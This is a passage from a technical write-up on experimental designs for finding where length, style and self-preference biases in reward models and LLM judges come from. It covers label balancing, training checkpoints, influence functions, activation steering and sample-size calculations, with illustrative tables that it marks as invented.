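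| Pretraining | Little change | Bias remains, at least in part | Bias changes | Bias is measurable before instruction tuning | Little change |
| Familiarity of the text | Little change | Bias remains, at least in part | Bias changes | Bias shifts as the model's own style changes | Verdicts move toward the author whose style is closer to the judge's |

Most of these experiments leave at least two possible causes. For example, balancing the labels can't show whether a bias came from human raters or a labelling model, and changing the base model can't show whether it came from pretraining or familiarity. Several causes may also act together, so it is more useful to ask how much each one contributes than which one is responsible.

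### Setting the labels by hand

An experimenter who controls the labels can measure how much of a preference they produce. For length, the experiment could go like this:

1. Write 10,000 arguments in a short and a long version, and have readers confirm that both versions give the same reasons.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair. To make a dataset in which 35% of labels favour the longer version, label it as preferred wherever the number is below 0.35. Use the same numbers to make datasets with shares of 50%, 65% and 80%.
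3. Add the same 10,000 ordinary pairs to every dataset. The arguments in these pairs differ in merit but not in length, and careful readers have labelled them, so the reward models still learn to judge reasons.
4. Make a fifth dataset that contains only the ordinary pairs.
5. Train reward models from two base models on all five datasets, with five random seeds each. That makes 50 reward models.
6. Score new arguments on other topics in both lengths, and average the score of the long version minus the score of the short one.

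The four labelled datasets contain the same texts, and raising the label share from 35% to 50% changes only about 15% of the length labels. Bradley–Terry scores are in log-odds, so the average gap can be compared directly with the log-odds of the label shares, which are −0.62 for 35%, 0 for 50%, 0.62 for 65% and 1.39 for 80%. The share of wins would be misleading here because the model is forced to choose a winner.

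This comparison works only if the two versions give the same reasons. Suppose the experimenter instead used pairs with unequal merit, the longer argument was better in half of them, and raters picked the better argument 90% of the time when lengths were equal. A 65% share for the longer argument would then correspond to about 1.5 points for length, not 0.62, because length would have to overcome differences in merit.

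The fifth dataset is needed because evenly split labels train the reward model to give both versions the same score, which can erase a preference that the base model already had. A gap of zero at 50% therefore doesn't show that the base model had no preference. The ordinary pairs contain no information about length, so a preference from the base model is more likely to survive training on the fifth dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for bold type and lists by deleting every formatted pair.

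Here is one invented set of results. Each figure is the average of five seeds, and individual seeds vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

| | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | Ordinary pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the labels | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.39 | – |
| Base model A | −0.55 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Base model B | −0.60 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 1.33 | −0.04 |

From the 35% to the 80% dataset, the labels' log-odds rise by 2.0 and the two models' gaps rise by 1.9. Neither model has a length preference when the labels are balanced or contain no information about length. The labels account for nearly all of the preference, and the choice of base model makes no difference.

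The same experiment could also give these results:

| | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | Ordinary pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the labels | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.39 | – |
| Base model A | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Base model B | −0.35 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The labels affect both models, whose gaps rise by about 1.2 over the same range. But model A scores the longer version about 0.35 points higher than model B does, whatever the labels. With balanced labels, A's gap of 0.38 means it gives the longer version a 59% chance of winning. The difference between two averages of five seeds has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the training data contain no length pairs, A's gap is 0.88, and training on balanced labels removes a little over half of it. This suggests that A inherited a preference for longer versions, which the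 labels only partly removed.

If the gaps rose faster than the labels' log-odds, the reward models would be exaggerating the preference in the labels. For example, a gap of 1.2 predicts a share of 77%, which would be too high if the labels' share were 65%. If both base models kept a gap of about 0.4 with balanced labels, the preference would have come from somewhere else, but the comparison couldn't show where. The two models might have learned it from similar web text, or the long versions might have contained extra support that the readers missed.

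As with OLMo and T5, a difference between base models could also come from their architecture or size. If the experimenter starts from instruction-tuned versions, repeating the 50% and ordinary-pairs conditions with each model's pretrained version would help show whether the difference arose during instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues came close to this design, but their reward models scored single words, and they used existing labels without setting their balance. An experiment with artificial labels shows how a given pattern of labels can affect a judge of arguments, but not whether real labels contain that pattern.

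### Testing each stage of training

When developers release the intermediate versions of a model, anyone can check when a bias appears. For a pretrained model, which may not answer a request for a verdict, an experimenter can show it both arguments, add the words "The stronger argument is the", and compare the probabilities of "first" and "second" as the next word. This has to be done in both orders:

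lean toward the long version = ½ × [log(P(first) / P(second)) with the long version first + log(P(second) / P(first)) with the short version first]

Suppose the model gives "first" a probability of 0.30 and "second" 0.15 when the long version comes first, and 0.24 and 0.16 when the short version comes first. The logarithms of the long version's probability divided by the short version's are 0.69 and −0.41, so the lean is their average, 0.14. Most of the apparent preference for the long version when it came first was due to the model's tendency to answer "first", which averaging cancels.

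To check that the model is comparing the arguments at all, the experimenter should include some pairs in which one argument is plainly nonsense. If the probabilities don't favour the sensible one, a lean near zero isn't evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares four released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Instruction tuning roughly doubled the paper's overall measure of bias, to 35.8%. The figure rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The component the paper calls deep bias stayed near its pretrained level after instruction tuning, and most of the later growth was in what it calls shallow bias. Testing only the final model would not have shown that part of the bias was already present after pretraining.

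Knowing the training stage at which a bias first appears isn't enough to identify its cause, because each stage changes both the data and the training method. A bias that first appears after DPO could come from the labels, from the texts in the preference pairs, or from an earlier tendency that DPO made visible. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one factor, such as the labels, while keeping the rest of the stage the same.

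Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for the positions models take on political and moral topics. They trained four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two instruction datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and saved versions during training. Each version answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

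The choice of instruction data had a large and early effect. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These differences match the data, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

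Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two standard datasets then changed the models' positions little or not at all. That understates one change, since one tuning method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They say the other changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style.

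If that explanation is right, their result can't be applied to rhetorical features. Training on preference pairs that differ mainly in style would do little to change a model's position on immigration, but it could teach the model which style is preferred. Testing how different checkpoints judge arguments might therefore show that preference tuning strongly affects biases about length or tone. Bhatia and colleagues also measured what models wrote, and a model's judgments of other people's arguments may change at a different stage of training.

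### Giving the same pairs to different raters

To test whether a bias came from human tastes or another model's labels, an experimenter can keep the texts the same and change only the labels. Two groups of people, given different instructions, and GPT-4.1 could each label the same pairs of arguments. If the raters are the source of the bias, reward models trained on the three sets of labels should differ in their biases. If all three models have the same bias but the sets of labels don't share it, something other than the raters must have caused it.

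Researchers need to examine raters' choices as well as ask them what they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities for AI responses with the ratings they gave. Length was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings, but the survey of priorities had not covered it. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points.

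The association with length was stronger in conversations about controversial topics, by 1.68 points per standard deviation. Raters who show little preference for length on recipes or code might therefore show a stronger one on arguments, so a relabelling study should use arguments. The ratings don't establish a bias, however, since the longer responses may have been better. They also leave much of each person's choice unexplained. Weights estimated from the first turn of a conversation correctly predicted which of two later responses a participant preferred only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

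Simulated raters cost less than real ones and can be made to differ in exactly one respect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds them from the HelpSteer2 data, in which people scored each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated rater adds up the four scores with its own weights and prefers the answer with the higher total. The rater treated as the expert uses weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 respectively, so it prefers the less verbose of two otherwise equal answers. Changing −0.33 to +0.33 would give a rater that prefers the more verbose one. Such an experiment can show how a preference passes into a reward model, but real raters are needed to find out how common the preference is.

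The same labels can also have different effects under different training methods. Bhatia and colleagues generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, labelled the supporting ones as preferred, and then reversed all the labels. For the smaller Llama on immigration, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty left the probability of support almost unchanged with either set of labels. DPO raised it by 0.53 with the original labels, but moved the model only partway toward opposition with the reversed ones. Weakening the drift penalty allowed larger changes. If new labels make no difference to a model, the penalty may have kept it close to its starting point.

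### Tracing a preference to training examples

Relabelling a whole dataset shows whether the labels matter, but not which ones. Influence functions estimate how a small increase in the weight of one training example would change a model's performance on a chosen test set. For a reward model, the influence of a training pair is

influence = −(gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's own loss)

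A gradient measures how a loss changes as each model parameter changes, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would increase the test loss. An experimenter looking for the source of a length bias would use a test set in which the shorter argument is better. Pairs with high positive influence on the loss for that set may be contributing to the bias.

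Min and colleagues tested the method by adding a bias to training data. They took 15,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, then trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B. Influence scores ranked a randomly chosen flipped pair above a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time. For labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the figure was 71%. Guessing would give 50%, and the other methods that produced a ranking reached about 60%.

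They also applied the method to the original labels. People checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on a test set of good, concise answers, and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 13 were mislabelled. The method evidently finds doubtful labels in real data, but more than a third of the labels it flagged were correct. A correct label can also push a model toward preferring longer answers when the better answer happens to be longer.

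The scores are approximations because a language model's H is far too large to calculate exactly. They also depend heavily on the test set. When Min and colleagues replaced theirs with examples from HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%.

The method's main limitation in tracing a bias to its origin is that it ranks only the preference pairs, so some pair will always come top, even if the whole bias was inherited from pretraining. The experimenter should therefore retrain the reward model without the top-ranked pairs and compare it with one retrained without the same number of random pairs. This comparison can still mislead. If most of the top-ranked pairs favour longer texts, for example, removing them leaves labels that favour shorter ones, which could suppress an inherited preference for length. A fall in that bias is evidence that the top-ranked pairs caused it only if the remaining labels favour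 longer and shorter texts equally often.

A simpler check is to record the score gap for every training pair as the reward model learns. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the preferred answer was usually the longer one in the pairs on which the model was most confident. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer. They suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy examples that favour length. But those examples would also be easy for a model that already preferred longer answers before this training, so the pattern fits inheritance as well.

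### Changing a judge's internal representation

Researchers can also intervene inside a judge model. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models score the same answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative notes like this one lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points.

For three open models, the researchers recorded the internal state, a long list of numbers, when the judge read an answer with the cue and without it. They summarised the differences as a direction, v, and then changed the state h at one layer:

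new state = h + α × v

A positive α made the judge score ordinary answers as if they came with the cue, and a negative α returned the scores of answers with the cue to nearly normal. A random direction of the same size had far less effect. The direction for a different bias had more effect than the random one but less than half as much as the correct one, so the biases seem to share only part of their representation.

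This is good evidence that changing the direction is enough to change the scores. Xu and colleagues claim only this, because the judge might normally produce the bias in another way. They also estimated the directions from answers whose scores had moved by at least two points, so they describe cases in which the cue had worked.

Subtracting a direction from a judge to remove a bias does not show where the bias came from. Human labels, model-written labels and pretraining could each produce a direction that lowers or raises the judge's scores, and subtracting it would work equally well in each case. The same applies to the length direction that *One Bias After Another* removes from reward models.

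An experimenter could learn more by combining the method with checkpoints. The first step would be to estimate a length direction in the pretrained model and test whether it also changes the verdicts of the judge built from that model. If it does, the representation existed before preference tuning. The preference for length may still have come later, because almost any language model needs to represent how long a text is. To find out when the preference arose, the experimenter would have to measure when scores or verdicts begin to depend on the direction, for example by removing it at each checkpoint and recording how much the bias toward longer arguments falls.

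### Changing the author

To test whether judges favor familiar style, the experimenter gives several writers, such as a person, a Llama model and a Qwen model, the same outline of reasons for closing Market Street and asks each for 150 words. Judges from both model families and a control judge from neither then compare the results. As in Awuni and colleagues' comparison of judges, a judge's preference for its own family's text suggests a bias toward familiar style only if it is stronger than the control judge's preference for that text.

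*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses this kind of control to check judges of an AI dental hygiene coach. It flags a judge for favouring a model from its own family only if the judge's result differs from the control judge's in the predicted direction and the 95% interval excludes zero. The control judge can also be biased, so several unrelated judges would be better than one.

Length and authorship can be hard to separate, so the writers must keep to the same length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of judges of medical answers, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, after accounting for the model that wrote them. Judges showed less self-preference on longer answers in that set, but more of it in longer conversations in another. Judges could therefore seem to favour a model's style when they are responding to the length of its answers,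 or seem to favour length when they are responding to style.

Authorship can also distort the balanced-label experiment. If a Llama model writes all the long versions and people write the short ones, a reward model built on Llama may prefer the long versions because they are familiar, which would look like an inherited preference for length. The same writer should produce both versions, as the double rewriting in RATE ensures, and that writer should be unrelated to either base model.

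### Rewrites, seeds and sample size

These tests all depend on rewrites that keep the argument's reasons the same. Experimenters can check this by having readers list the reasons in each version, without knowing which is the rewrite, and dropping pairs whose lists differ. They should report how many pairs they drop, because a rewriter that often adds reasons has probably also added some that the readers missed.

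Differences between seeds are easy to mistake for differences between causes. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied slightly more from seed to seed than knowledge-test scores. Even averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), though the lighter training method may partly explain this. In the second invented table, a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds instead of 0.1 would raise the standard error of the difference between base models to 0.19. The 0.35-point difference would then be less than two standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

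The number of test pairs matters separately. Suppose a judge has to choose one version from each pair, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% against an even split, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of pairs required is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 60% in a single judge, a test would need about 190 pairs. For a preference of 65%, it would need about 85. With the 100 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature, the preference would have to be about 64% or stronger. Distinguishing a judge at 55% from another at 50% would take more, roughly 1,560 pairs for each judge if they see different pairs.

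The calculation assumes independent pairs, but four rewrites of the same Market Street argument are not independent, because a judge that favors one long version will probably favor the others. If verdicts on rewrites of the same argument have a correlation of 0.3, using four rewrites per argument raises the number of pairs needed from 780 to about 1,480. Adding pairs also does not address variation between seeds. Ten thousand test pairs would measure one reward model very precisely, but would not show whether another seed would have produced a different one.
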